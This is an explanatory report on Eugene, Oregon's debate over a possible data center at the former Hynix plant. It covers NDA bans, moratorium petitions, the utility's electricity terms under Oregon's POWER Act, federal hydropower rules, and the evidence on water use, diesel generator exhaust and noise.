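The order also would not force a developer to reveal its name, because an NDA ban does not prevent a company from sending a lawyer in its place. Kloos filed the Hynix inquiry on July 14, and Beyond Toxics' guide cites a local news story about it from July 20. Residents could read what his client wanted to do with the property, but Kloos did not name the client.

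In Portland, councilors Angelita Morillo, Tiffany Koyama Lane and Mitch Green instead introduced a resolution urging the city administrator, Raymond C. Lee III, not to sign nondisclosure agreements with data center builders. They also asked for "transparent public processes related to data centers". About a dozen people testified for the resolution in committee. The committee approved it 4–0 and sent it to the full council's September 9 agenda. At that point Portland, like Eugene, had no application for a new data center.

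Portland's resolution only urges the administrator to avoid NDAs, while Haruyama's order forbids her employees to sign them. Koyama Lane also submitted an amendment declaring that Portland's council intended to pursue a moratorium or zoning restriction on all hyperscale data centers "at the earliest time". Haruyama's order includes no such commitment, and as city manager she could not have made one for Eugene's council. Salem's council had voted in July to explore its own NDA ban, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies* (2026).

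### The campaign in Lane County and Springfield

Opponents appealed to the Lane County Board of Commissioners on November 3. Barnett asked for a moratorium, telling the board that a data center would not benefit the community and that EWEB could not handle a large increase in water use. She also said the commissioners could change the zoning that had blocked the Hynix project, but Eugene's city council controls the plant's zoning. A county moratorium would matter most if a developer chose a rural site instead of Eugene.

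Brock presented a petition that he and others had been circulating for two weeks. He said it had well over 300 signatures. It has four demands:

- an immediate data center moratorium, extended to 240 days
- no public subsidies for large data centers
- restrictive zoning to stop companies from building or operating large data centers in the county
- a ban on NDAs with companies interested in such projects.

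The moratorium would last twice as long as the 120-day one Hillsboro adopted in July. The zoning demand amounts to a lasting ban on large data centers, so the petitioners wanted the county's moratorium to lead to prohibition. The subsidy demand goes beyond the main requests in the Eugene testimony guide. It could make a site less profitable for the developer even where zoning allows a data center.

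The commissioners had already instructed staff in October to prepare an ordinance against secrecy in industrial projects. Brock asked them to make a ban on data center nondisclosure agreements permanent instead of letting it end in 2027. He said lawmakers in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio had introduced bills against such agreements, but Oregon counties would have to act for themselves until the state did.

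In neighboring Springfield, the city manager said in October that the city was not in talks about a data center and did not use NDAs. Schrock-Clevenger (2026), in *City manager says Springfield is not in data-center talks*, reported the statement after the City Council's meeting on October 19. The statement did not commit Springfield to refusing a future proposal, and a moratorium in Eugene would not apply there.

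### November 23 and the discussion planned for December 14

Data centers came up again during public comment at the Eugene council's November 23 meeting. Pardee (2026), in *Public comment*, called AI data centers ugly and forbidding, and contrasted them with the city's library, which she said was beautiful and welcomed everyone. Miguel Rivas said that neither Eugene nor Springfield seemed interested in having data centers built, but that people would keep raising the subject because there was still no moratorium. He hoped councilors would come out of their upcoming discussion with a decision they could be proud of.

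Several speakers objected to AI itself as well as to data centers. Taryn Brevig opposed data centers and mass surveillance, and warned that working-class people would suffer most if an "AI bubble" burst. Jenn McEndree linked data centers to job losses, war and the local campaign against Flock, which makes license plate cameras. She also said that only "the temporary data center moratorium" and zoning rules protected residents. She may have meant Kotek's pause on state land, since Eugene had no moratorium of its own.

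These broader objections help explain why the issue draws people who might not otherwise attend a zoning discussion. They are less useful to councilors deciding what to put in the land-use code. Eugene can decide where data centers may be built, but keeping them out would not stop employers or police from using AI that runs elsewhere. Local officials could more easily act on Brock's question that evening about how EWEB could supply a large data center without raising electricity prices for residents.

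Brevig also asked the council to ban public subsidies for data center companies. She wanted councilors to take the comments into their work sessions "as if we were there in the room". In these sessions, councilors discuss a subject in detail, usually with staff and without public comment.

City spokesperson Lindsay Selser announced on September 8 that the council was "tentatively scheduled" to discuss "Data Centers in the Zoning/Land Use Code" on December 14. She also said the city had created its data center web page after Kloos's request prompted "significant interest and questions within the community", and that staff would update it as new information became available. Speakers on November 23 still expected a discussion soon, which Brock described as a work session on zoning, but their comments do not confirm the date.

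The title of the December discussion suggests changes to the zoning code, which could include a permanent ban or rules limiting data centers to certain places. Councilors could also ask staff to prepare a moratorium while they work on those changes. City staff do not appear to have published options for the council by December 6.

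## What would a large data center do to Eugene's electricity supply and bills?

A data center using the 84 megawatts once advertised at the Hynix site would consume about as much electricity as 44,000 homes. Its effect on other customers' bills would depend mainly on the terms it agreed with the Eugene Water & Electric Board (EWEB). Oregon's POWER Act requires Portland General Electric to impose strict terms on large data centers, but EWEB sets its own terms and does not appear to have published detailed ones for a user of that size. A federal rule would keep such a data center from getting EWEB's cheapest power, which weakens the campaign's claim that Eugene would be a haven for low energy costs.

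### How a new user can raise other customers' bills

A utility sets its rates to recover its total costs. A large new customer adds to both costs and revenue, and other customers pay more if the added revenue doesn't cover the added costs.

Before the data center uses any electricity, the utility may have to pay for a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the transmission grid, and for larger lines to feed it. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), which sets PGE's terms for data centers, cites a cost of $26 million for a 20-megawatt user. The commission used that figure to estimate that a user of more than 100 megawatts could require over $100 million of transmission work alone. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer watchdog, told the commission that PGE often builds equipment two years before the data center opens. If the utility adds that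 cost to general rates right away, households start paying for the equipment before anyone uses it.

A utility with cheap long-term supplies may also have to buy the extra power at higher market prices. If it averages that cost into everyone's rates, existing customers pay part of it. PGE testified that growth in demand had brought in $40.8 million of revenue but had raised its power costs by more, leaving a shortfall of about $12.4 million that its rates did not assign to the customers causing the growth.

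A large user could also leave, and the remaining customers may then have to finish paying for what the utility built to serve it. Commission staff put the economic life of the equipment at 50 to 70 years and warned that no other industry could fully reuse the largest installations. Hynix closed its Eugene plant after about ten years.

A large user can also lower other customers' bills. If it pays more than it adds in costs, the surplus helps cover expenses the utility would have anyway, such as maintaining old lines. A user with steady demand is well suited to this because it uses the equipment day and night. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on the price the user pays and how long it must keep paying.

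### An illustration using the Hynix substation

Nobody has given a size for the Eugene project, so any estimate is only illustrative. LoopNet's *Eugene Technology Center*, a 2017 listing for the plant, advertised two 42-megawatt units in the site's substation, for a total of 84 megawatts, with the potential to double that capacity.

Data centers do not run at their maximum all the time. PGE's data center customers have a load factor of 79%, meaning that their average use is 79% of their peak. At that rate, the sum for an 84-megawatt data center is:

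- 84 megawatts × 0.79 = about 66 megawatts on average
- 66.4 megawatts × 8,760 hours = about 581,000 megawatt-hours a year
- 66,400 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per home = about 44,000 homes.

The 1.5 kilowatts is the campaign's own figure for an average house. For comparison, EWEB has about 96,000 customers, including businesses.

The data center's average use would equal about 11% of EWEB's 1998 peak of 627 megawatts. Its share of EWEB's average load would be larger, because a utility's average load is always lower than its peak. Assuming EWEB's average load is half the 1998 peak, the share would be about 21%, though a current average from EWEB would give a firmer answer.

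The advertised 84 megawatts may also overstate what a data center could use. The listing describes the two units as having a "redundant feed", which suggests one could back up the other. In that case the dependable capacity might be only 42 megawatts, close to the "more than 40" that a trade publication reported in 2012. However, a developer who doubled the substation would have 168 megawatts.

| Capacity | Average use at 79% | Megawatt-hours a year | Homes at 1.5 kW |
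|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 20 MW | 173,000 | 13,000 |
| 42 MW (one Hynix unit) | 33 MW | 291,000 | 22,000 |
| 84 MW (both units) | 66 MW | 581,000 | 44,000 |
| 100 MW | 79 MW | 692,000 | 53,000 |
| 168 MW (doubled) | 133 MW | 1,163,000 | 88,000 |

The same method gives about 13,000 homes for 25 megawatts and 53,000 for 100 megawatts, using Beyond Toxics' own figure of 1.5 kilowatts per home and a 79% load factor. The group's estimates of 20,000 and 80,000 homes are therefore roughly 50% too high, though they are the right order of magnitude.

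Household equivalents are unreliable. Seattle's publicly owned utility, Seattle City Light (2026), equates 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) with 2,000 homes, or about 5 kilowatts per home. That is roughly four times the figure Seattle's City Council used for its moratorium. The utility may have used homes' peak demand instead of their average. By its conversion, a 100-megawatt data center would equal only about 20,000 homes.

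### What the POWER Act requires

The POWER Act applies to data centers that use, or can use, at least 20 megawatts from an investor-owned utility. The utility must put them in a separate rate class and sign each one to a contract of at least ten years with a minimum payment. Regulators must limit the risk that other customers will pay the data centers' costs.

The Oregon Public Utility Commission first applied the act on May 7, 2026, in its order for PGE. Its main terms would work as follows for an 84-megawatt data center in PGE's territory:

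| Term | Rule for PGE | At 84 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 10 years at 20 MW, plus a year for each further 10 MW, up to 30 years | About 16 years |
| Minimum charge for generation and transmission | 90% of contracted capacity | Payment for at least 75.6 MW, even if it uses less |
| Local distribution equipment | User pays the full cost of expansion | Depends on how much new equipment it needs |
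| Exit fee | Remaining value of local equipment, plus the minimum charges for the rest of the contract or three years, whichever is greater | Six years of minimum charges if it leaves after year 10 |
| Penalty for exceeding contracted capacity | Four times the transmission rate and 1.5 times the generation rate | Applies above 84 MW |
| Extra surcharge | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour from 100 MW | None |

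These terms address the risks of new equipment and of a customer leaving early. The minimum charge discourages a developer from reserving far more capacity than it needs, and the penalty discourages it from reserving too little. PGE can refund some or all of the exit fee if another customer takes over the capacity within three years.

PGE had proposed a minimum charge of 80% and argued that a higher one might deter data centers from coming to Oregon. The commission chose 90% because data centers use their share of the system so steadily that other customers get little benefit from it. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called the state's approach "out of step" with other states (Samayoa, 2026, *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity*).

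The commission also ordered PGE to hold new data centers in a queue until each has a reliable supply plan that does not impede Oregon's clean electricity law. That law requires PGE to cut emissions from the power it sells to 80% below a baseline by 2030 and to zero by 2040. A data center can move ahead of others in the queue by bringing its own clean power or agreeing to reduce its use when supplies are short. PGE argued that the queue was illegal because a utility must serve customers in its area. The commission answered that the queue delays service without denying it.

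The surcharge pays for energy efficiency, home repairs and similar help for households that struggle with their bills. A 100-megawatt data center with a 79% load factor would pay about $6.9 million a year. The commission justified the charge by arguing that very large users raise costs across the region in real but hard-to-measure ways.

### What happened to PGE's rates

On July 8, PGE's rates rose 29.7% for data centers and other large industrial users and fell 1.3% for households (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*). A typical household saves about $1.91 a month.

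Before the act, PGE's data centers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households paid close to 20. A 29.7% increase would bring the data centers' price to about 10.4 cents, still roughly half the household rate. That gap does not prove a subsidy, because each kilowatt-hour costs less to deliver to large users, who take power at higher voltages and rely less on local poles and small transformers.

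The household saving is a better measure of how much cost the old rates had shifted onto other customers. The commission told PGE to divide up the total revenue the commission had already approved, so the change mostly moved costs between customer groups. By that measure the shift was modest, about $23 a year for a typical household. PGE's bills had risen nearly 50% in five years. Climate Solutions (2026), an advocacy group that took part in the case, blames data center growth for part of that increase but also names rising natural gas prices.

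The saving may understate the problem because the commission left some costs unresolved. The Citizens' Utility Board calculated that PGE spent $210 million in 2025 because of data center growth in Hillsboro. It testified that two substations there serve no households, while PGE said they serve a range of customers. The commission told PGE to study who caused the upgrades and present the results in its next general rate case.

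Pacific Power, Oregon's second-largest investor-owned utility, followed in September by agreeing to charge data center operators directly for the new energy projects and infrastructure their facilities need, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Pacific Power and State Regulators Near Deal* (2026). In November, Megaw (2026) reported in *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs* that the state had approved new rules for the company.

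### Would data centers come to Eugene to avoid the act?

In its order, the state commission took seriously the possibility that data centers would choose areas outside the act, a risk much like the one behind Beyond Toxics' "havens" prediction. The Citizens' Utility Board agreed that they might. Amazon also argued that PGE's queue could push demand onto other systems. The commission adopted the queue anyway, but acknowledged that the rules should not reward companies for moving to avoid them.

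Past development gives the prediction some support. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Facilitator Meeting Summary* (2026) describes especially strong growth in data center demand in areas served by investor-owned utilities and rural electric cooperatives, and cooperatives are also outside the act. But much of that development came before the act, so companies must have had other reasons for choosing those areas, such as land, available power and tax breaks.

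Attorney Bill Kloos sent the Eugene inquiry to the city on July 14, a week after regulators approved PGE's new rates. At most, the timing suggests that his client may have noticed the difference. But the Hynix plant also had its own substation and had attracted a data center plan in 2012, long before the act.

EWEB says its customers already have similar protection. In an August 2025 article, it pointed to its elected board and its cost-of-service analysis, which works out what each class of customer costs the system so that EWEB can set rates to match.

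This answer is sound for dividing ordinary costs but less complete for a very large user. A cost-of-service analysis can assign a data center its full share of this year's costs without requiring it to stay for the next 16 years. In PGE's territory, long contracts and exit fees protect against early departure, but EWEB's article does not mention either.

EWEB's largest general business class covers customers using 501 to 10,000 kilowatts (10 megawatts), according to a notice about its 2026 rates (EWEB, 2025). A data center at the Hynix site could use 84 megawatts, more than eight times that maximum, so EWEB would probably need a new rate class or an individual contract.

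On October 6 Laura Allen, speaking for the Churchill Area Neighbors association, whose area includes the plant, asked EWEB for "complete transparency" about its dealings with any data center applicant. Commissioner John Brown replied that the board had no hidden agendas and shared the neighbors' concerns, according to Whole Community News' *EWEB hears public comment on data centers, fish passage* (2026). "We have policies already about big, big loads and water and everything else," he said, without describing them. Whole Community News' *Public comments on EWEB rates, data centers, safe water for food gardens* (2026) reports that Alejandro Garcia Iboa had asked the board a month earlier for stronger protections against data center costs.

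A publicly owned utility can still set strict terms for data centers. Seattle City Light created a separate rate class for those that request 10 megavolt-amperes or more, half the POWER Act's threshold, to make them pay for the wholesale power and infrastructure they need. It promised that existing customers would not absorb those costs. Adopting such terms before a developer asks for service would put EWEB's commissioners in a stronger position.

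### The federal limit on cheap power

The word "haven" also suggests cheap electricity, but that part of the campaign's claim is weaker. EWEB's rates benefit from cheap federal hydropower, and its new contract with the Bonneville Power Administration runs through 2044 and secures energy worth $2.5 billion to $3 billion, according to Orlowski. A large data center could not simply get power under that contract at the same price.

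The federal Northwest Power Act of 1980 defines a "new large single load" as a new facility, or an expansion of an existing one, that raises a utility's power needs by 10 average megawatts or more within 12 months. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year. Bonneville does not supply such a load at the low rate it charges public utilities for their ordinary needs. The utility must pay Bonneville a rate based on the cost of new supplies or find the power elsewhere. Some utilities also set separate rates for these customers. Benton PUD, a public utility in Washington state, includes such a rate schedule in its *Rates and Policies Booklet*.

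At a 79% load factor, the 84-megawatt example would use about 66 average megawatts, more than six times the threshold. Even a conventional 25-megawatt data center would use about 20 average megawatts. Only a data center smaller than about 12.7 megawatts would stay below the threshold from the start.

Because the law counts growth over 12 months, a company might try to expand by slightly less than 10 average megawatts each year. Reaching the full 84 megawatts that way would take at least seven years, too slow for a developer in a hurry. EWEB would still need to watch for it, because existing customers would be sharing their cheap power with the data center in the meantime.

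EWEB has urged Bonneville to be careful in how it shares its cheapest power. Bonneville divides its supply into Tier 1, which is mostly the low-cost output of the existing federal system, and Tier 2, which covers needs beyond that. In comments to the agency, EWEB (2023) preferred "robust tier 2 products" to open-ended additions to Tier 1 and wanted a balance between utilities with growing demand and those with flat or falling demand. A large data center would move EWEB toward the growing group.

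The federal rule protects customers only if EWEB charges the data center what its power costs. EWEB would lose about $5.8 million a year for every cent per kilowatt-hour it undercharged the 84-megawatt data center in the example. Split equally among its 96,000 customers, that would be about $61 each, or $5 a month. A household's share would probably be smaller, since businesses use more power and would pay more of the total.

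Eugene is therefore unlikely to offer a large data center much cheaper electricity. It could offer easier conditions, because the state does not require a minimum charge, exit fee or clean power queue there, unless EWEB's commissioners impose their own requirements.

### What regional demand means for Eugene

Oregon's 111 data centers already consume nearly a quarter of the state's electricity, according to OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026). Nanguneri's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one other state* (2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that only Virginia has more hyperscale data centers or more demand from them on its grid.

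Few of Oregon's data centers are near Eugene. About 81% of the operating facilities are in Washington, Morrow, Umatilla and Crook counties, according to *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026). Morrow and Umatilla have more than 50, largely because of Amazon, according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Another 32 are planned or under construction across the state, which would add about 31% to existing floor space. Western Oregon has the larger share of these projects.

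In December 2025, EWEB cited a utility group's forecast that Northwest electricity demand would rise 30% in a decade. Electric cars and heat pumps account for some of the increase, but EWEB called data centers the largest driver of rapid near-term growth. The consultancy E3 expects the region to build data centers that use about 3 gigawatts by 2030, while other experts expect far less, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026).

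None of these forecasts supports the campaign's claim that AI data centers will double Oregon's energy consumption within five years. EWEB puts Oregon's electricity demand at roughly 9 gigawatts. Even if every data center in E3's regional forecast were built in Oregon, they would add about a third to that demand.

The risk of a shortage is better supported, but it depends on the weather. E3 also studied a severe cold snap during a dry year, when the dams produce less. Its initial results showed a possible shortfall across the Greater Northwest of 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 9 gigawatts by 2030, enough to cause rolling blackouts. The Public Generating Pool, a trade group that includes EWEB, commissioned the study, and its member utilities have an interest in building more supply. The state's advisory committee also heard that the region needs large infrastructure projects even without the expected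 growth in data centers.

A data center in Eugene would make it harder for EWEB to meet demand in such a cold snap. EWEB's 1998 record for peak demand came in December, when homes needed heat, and a data center would be running then too. At full capacity, the 84-megawatt example would add 13% to that peak. Four-hour batteries would not help much, because the study found that cold spells in the Northwest can last about 100 hours.

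A data center that could reduce its use on request would be much easier to serve. EWEB's chief energy resources officer, Brian Booth, has said utilities will need to work with large customers to manage demand in a crisis. In the PGE case, a company called Verrus proposed special terms for data centers able to cut at least 20 megawatts or 25% of their peak, whichever was greater. Under those terms, the 84-megawatt example would have to cut 21 megawatts. The commission declined to create a separate class but said it would consider credits in individual contracts. EWEB could negotiate something similar, though a data center that switched to diesel generators to reduce its demand would worsen air quality.

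Keeping data centers out of Eugene would avoid these local risks, but those built elsewhere would still affect EWEB's customers because EWEB buys power in the same regional market. Bonneville's costs also directly affect bills in Eugene. In October 2025, EWEB raised household electricity rates by 2.7% to cover an increase from Bonneville (Connors, 2025, *The Bonneville Power Administration Rate Change and Your EWEB Bill*). Even without a data center in the city, bills are likely to rise again in February 2027, partly to pay for a new water treatment plant (Chinowsky, 2026, *EWEB customers likely to see rates increase starting in February*).

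## How well supported are the fears about water, air and noise?

A data center at the former Hynix plant probably would not strain the Eugene Water & Electric Board's water supply by itself, though its water use could vary almost tenfold depending on the cooling system. Diesel exhaust is a well-established health hazard, but the backup generators that emit it run for few hours in most years. Noise can be a serious nuisance to people who live close by, and nobody can predict it for Eugene without a site plan.

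### How cooling uses water and power

Data centers use water mainly to cool their servers. In evaporative cooling, part of the water turns to vapor and takes the heat with it. As much as 80% of the water a site draws can evaporate, according to *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Oregon university researchers for the state's data center committee. A closed-loop system circulates the same water through sealed pipes and loses very little. Air cooling blows outside air over the servers and works best in cold weather. Some data centers switch methods with the season.

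The term "closed-loop" can mislead because the sealed pipes only carry heat out of the server room, and the operator still has to release that heat outdoors. Dry coolers and chillers do this with fans and compressors and use almost no water, while cooling towers evaporate water. If a developer promised Eugene closed-loop cooling, the city would need to ask what equipment would release the heat outdoors.

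Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. Josh Hatch, a consultant at Brightworks Sustainability, explained this tradeoff to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in March, according to *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 2* (2026). Google's *2023 data center water profile* (2023) reports a "cooling overhead" of 6% at the company's water-cooled second campus in The Dalles, compared with an industry average of 57%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of water, because the industry average is global and includes many older buildings. At an 84-megawatt data center on the Hynix site, each 1% increase in electricity use would add about 5,800 megawatt-hours a year, roughly what 440 homes use.

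Power stations consume water too. Cochran and colleagues cite a federal laboratory's estimate that generating electricity for US data centers consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, compared with 17 billion for on-site cooling. A dry-cooled data center in Eugene could therefore save local water but increase consumption elsewhere. On-site consumption is growing and could reach 60 billion to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026).

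### Google's water use in The Dalles

Opponents often point to The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River. City officials fought for 13 months to keep Google's water use secret, then settled with The Oregonian and released ten years of records, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) gives later city figures, and OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) gives the total for 2025.

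| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | – |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2023 | 384 | – |
| 2024 | 434 | About a third |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 | Nearly 40% |

These totals are for water the city delivered. Google's figure for 2021 is lower, at almost 275 million gallons, probably because it leaves out water that went down the drain. The two figures would be consistent if a little under 80% of the delivered water evaporated.

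Sierra Barnett told Lane County's commissioners on November 3 that the recent data center in The Dalles had increased "their water usage by over 50% just in one year", according to Whole Community News. The records do not support that figure. Google's water use there rose 13% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, and took four years, from 2021 to 2025, to grow by more than half. If she meant the whole city's use, the claim is further off, because Google's increase of about 113 million gallons in 2025 equaled about 9% of the city's total use in 2024.

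Her underlying concern has better support. Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026) reports that Google used more than five times as much water in 2025 as in 2012, and that its use could grow to 1.4 billion gallons a year, about two and a half times the 2025 total.

The Dalles has not run short, however. Its plans show enough water for current demand, but a possible shortfall on peak days decades from now unless the city adds supplies. When a councilor asked in May whether Google had caused "significant structural capacity challenges", the public works director said it had not, Columbia Gorge News reported. Google has paid for about $28 million of water works there, including a system that stores treated water underground.

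Residents still face large increases in their water bills. The city projects that a typical household's monthly bill will rise from about $55 to $152 by 2044. Officials mainly blame a treatment plant that is about 75 years old and pipes that are nearly 80, which would need replacing even without Google. But the same plans project that commercial and industrial demand will more than double while household demand barely grows, so some of the new capacity is for companies like Google.

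### How much water might a data center use in Eugene?

Hillsboro's climate is closer to Eugene's. About 14 data center sites there used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's water, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). That is less than one solar panel factory in the city once used. Most of the sites have closed-loop cooling, so Hillsboro is good evidence that data centers can run on little water. The sites average about 22,000 gallons a day each, but that average is a poor guide to how much an 84-megawatt site would use without knowing how much power the Hillsboro sites use.

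Three other figures allow a rough estimate of water use for a site of that size using 581,000 megawatt-hours a year. According to Cochran and colleagues, a large campus in central Oregon consumed about 70 million gallons of water and 1.7 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 41 gallons per megawatt-hour. *Data Centers Impacts on Water*, a slide deck by Campbell (2026) for the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, gives a higher rate of 100 million gallons a year for 100 megawatts. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.56 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the upper limit is about 227 million gallons a year, for a data center that removed all its heat this way.

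| Basis for the estimate | Evaporated per day (gallons) | Drawn per day if 80% evaporates | Share of 19.4 million gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Oregon campus | 66,000 | 82,000 | 0.4% |
| Columbia Riverkeeper's rate | 230,000 | 288,000 | 1.5% |
| Evaporation removes all the heat | 620,000 | 780,000 | 4% |

The last column uses the daily capacity of the treatment plant that EWEB plans to build on the Willamette River. The utility's existing plant on the McKenzie River would also supply water, so the share of EWEB's total capacity would be smaller. A comparison with EWEB's current summer demand would be even more useful. The all-evaporative design could draw close to a million gallons on a hot day at full power.

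These estimates suggest that EWEB could absorb one data center of this size, although Barnett said it could not absorb a large increase in water use. Eugene's mild climate should also allow air cooling for much of the year. Treating water is a bigger problem for EWEB than getting it from the river. *Financial details make EWEB commissioners consider smaller Willamette River treatment plant* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that EWEB's only plant must shut down temporarily for maintenance in the coming years, and that the utility could lose its Willamette allocation if it isn't using the water by 2033. A second plant, on the Willamette, would cost an estimated $431 million. If a data center opened before that plant was finished, it would add demand while EWEB had no backup.

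Beyond Toxics wrote in its testimony guide that 99.9% of Lane County residents were living in drought conditions and that a data center would take water from homes and businesses, but the county drought figure does not measure EWEB's supply. The timing of water use is a better argument, because data centers need the most cooling in summer, when rivers run low and fish need cool water. Ivan Gall, Oregon's water resources director, told the state committee that the state has already allocated more summer surface water than many streams can supply.

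A 2017 LoopNet listing for the Hynix plant advertised a "water discharge capacity" of 1.2 million gallons a day. This is the amount of wastewater the site could discharge, so it isn't evidence of how much fresh water EWEB could deliver. Even with all-evaporative cooling, the data center would send about 160,000 gallons a day to the sewer, 13% of the advertised capacity, because most of its water would evaporate. Chip plants discharge much more of the water they use, after rinsing silicon wafers with it.

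If the council's main worry is water, it could regulate cooling instead of banning data centers. The Southern Nevada Water Authority has stopped allowing new evaporative cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, according to Cochran and colleagues. Woodburn, north of Salem, based a moratorium on concerns about water. A cooling rule would push developers toward systems that need more electricity, so EWEB would have to plan for both water and electricity demand.

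### Warmer water, nitrates and PFAS

Campaigners say data center wastewater is warm and contains nitrates and PFAS. The city's finding of "offensive external impacts" also drew on such concerns. There is good evidence for the heat and little for PFAS, while the evidence for nitrates depends on the circumstances.

Some cooling water leaves the site warm, and warm water can harm salmon and other fish. Staff at the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) told Cochran and colleagues that temperature and trace metals were the most important things to watch. In Eugene the water would normally go through the sewer to the regional treatment plant and mix with other wastewater before reaching the Willamette. Mixing would weaken the effect, though the plant would still have to meet its own temperature limits.

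When water evaporates, the nitrate dissolved in it stays behind and becomes more concentrated. If 80% of the water evaporates, the remaining fifth holds all the original nitrate, at about five times the concentration. This happens even if the data center adds no nitrate, but only if the water already contains some. Columbia Riverkeeper says data centers are worsening nitrate contamination in Umatilla and Morrow counties, where groundwater is already polluted, but its slides include no measurements to show how much. EWEB's water comes from the McKenzie River, so Eugene should not expect the same problem.

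PFAS could enter the water from a contaminated supply or from some industrial products. Columbia Riverkeeper says data center discharge "can contain" them, but again gives no concentrations. Beyond Toxics cites a 2026 law journal article whose title refers to "information gaps". Hillsboro has never detected PFAS in its drinking water, but that is the water entering the data centers, so the result doesn't show whether their discharge contains PFAS.

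Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. DEQ's deputy water administrator, Mike Kucinski, told the state committee that some data centers were reluctant to share details of their source water, recirculation and additives. He knew of no universal requirement to test the water they discharge. Operators use chemicals to control corrosion, mineral scale and microbes, but Cochran and colleagues found little information about what reaches the sewer. The committee's final report of December 2 calls for detailed water reporting, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). Eugene would not have to wait for the state, because a city can require test results as a condition of connecting to the sewer.

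### Exhaust from backup generators

When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for the seconds or minutes that diesel generators need to start. Operators also run each generator regularly to test it. The engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles that can reach deep into the lungs. Beyond Toxics is right that diesel exhaust contributes to asthma, heart disease and lung disease. The harm from a data center's exhaust depends on how many generators it has, how many hours they run and how close they are to the nearest homes.

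Federal rules allow emergency generators to run as long as necessary in an emergency but limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. The Lane Regional Air Protection Agency, which issues industrial air permits in the county, could set a tighter limit for a particular site. When members of the state committee asked in June whether Oregon's POWER Act covered backup diesel generation, the answer was "Not directly", according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (2026).

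The table gives a rough upper estimate for 84 megawatts of generators running at full load. It assumes the engines burn 71 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour and just meet federal limits. Emergency generators may meet the older Tier 2 standard, which limits nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons together to 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour. The Tier 4 standard for large generators limits nitrogen oxides alone to 0.67 grams per kilowatt-hour.

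| Hours per year | Diesel (gallons) | Tier 2 emissions (metric tons) | Tier 4 emissions (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (an hour a month) | 72,000 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 (the testing limit) | 600,000 | 54 | 5.6 |

Cleaner engines could therefore cut this pollution by about 90%. Their exhaust-treatment equipment raises the price, and it takes time to warm up, so the reduction is smaller during short tests. The old chip plant had 10 megawatts of generators, about an eighth of the capacity in this example.

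Annual emissions totals can obscure high pollution on individual days. A long power failure would start every generator at once. In Eugene, that could happen during a winter storm, followed by still air that traps exhaust in the valley. The January 2024 ice storm left parts of Lane County without power for days. Anyone reviewing a permit should ask for air quality modeling that covers this situation as well as routine generator testing.

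Large batteries could replace generators in short outages without exhaust. Four hours of backup for 84 megawatts would take 336 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost about $100 million at an assumed installed price of $300 per kilowatt-hour. That would not last through an ice storm, so a developer would probably keep some diesel generators. Batteries also face opposition, and Hillsboro included battery storage in its moratorium.

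Beyond Toxics also says that diesel generator use tripled nationally in five years because of data centers. The guide doesn't specify whether "use" means generators installed or hours run. A large increase in generators that seldom run would be much less harmful than the same increase in hours run.

### Eugene's goal of halving fossil fuel use

Eugene's climate recovery ordinance calls for the community to halve its total fossil fuel use from the 2010 level by 2030. Beyond Toxics argues that a data center would undermine this goal through its generators and its electricity use. The electricity use is a much larger issue than the generators.

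Testing could burn at most 600,000 gallons of diesel, about as much fuel as 1,200 cars use in a year at 500 gallons each. That would release around 6,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, though ordinary testing would release much less. If gas-fired power stations supplied all of the data center's 581,000 megawatt-hours, at about 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, they would release roughly 230,000 metric tons, almost 40 times the maximum from testing.

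A data center this large would not qualify for Bonneville's cheapest power, so EWEB might have to buy from the regional market. Oregon's clean electricity law does not apply to EWEB, but the utility's commissioners could require new clean power in the contract. If they don't, the campaign's climate argument is strong, although fuel burned at a distant power station may not count toward Eugene's own target.

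Renewable diesel works in most existing engines and could replace the generators' fossil fuel. That would help with the city's goal but do less for neighbors, who would still breathe exhaust.

### Noise from fans and generators

The main sources of noise at a data center are its fans, pumps and chillers, which hum day and night, and its generators, which are louder but run only occasionally. At the November county meeting, Robert Brock spoke of families trying to sleep through "the whine of diesel generators". Where a data center has reliable grid power, its cooling equipment is more likely than its generators to keep people awake.

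A noise figure in decibels is of little use without the distance from the source and the number of machines. In open air, the level from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so ten identical machines are about 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

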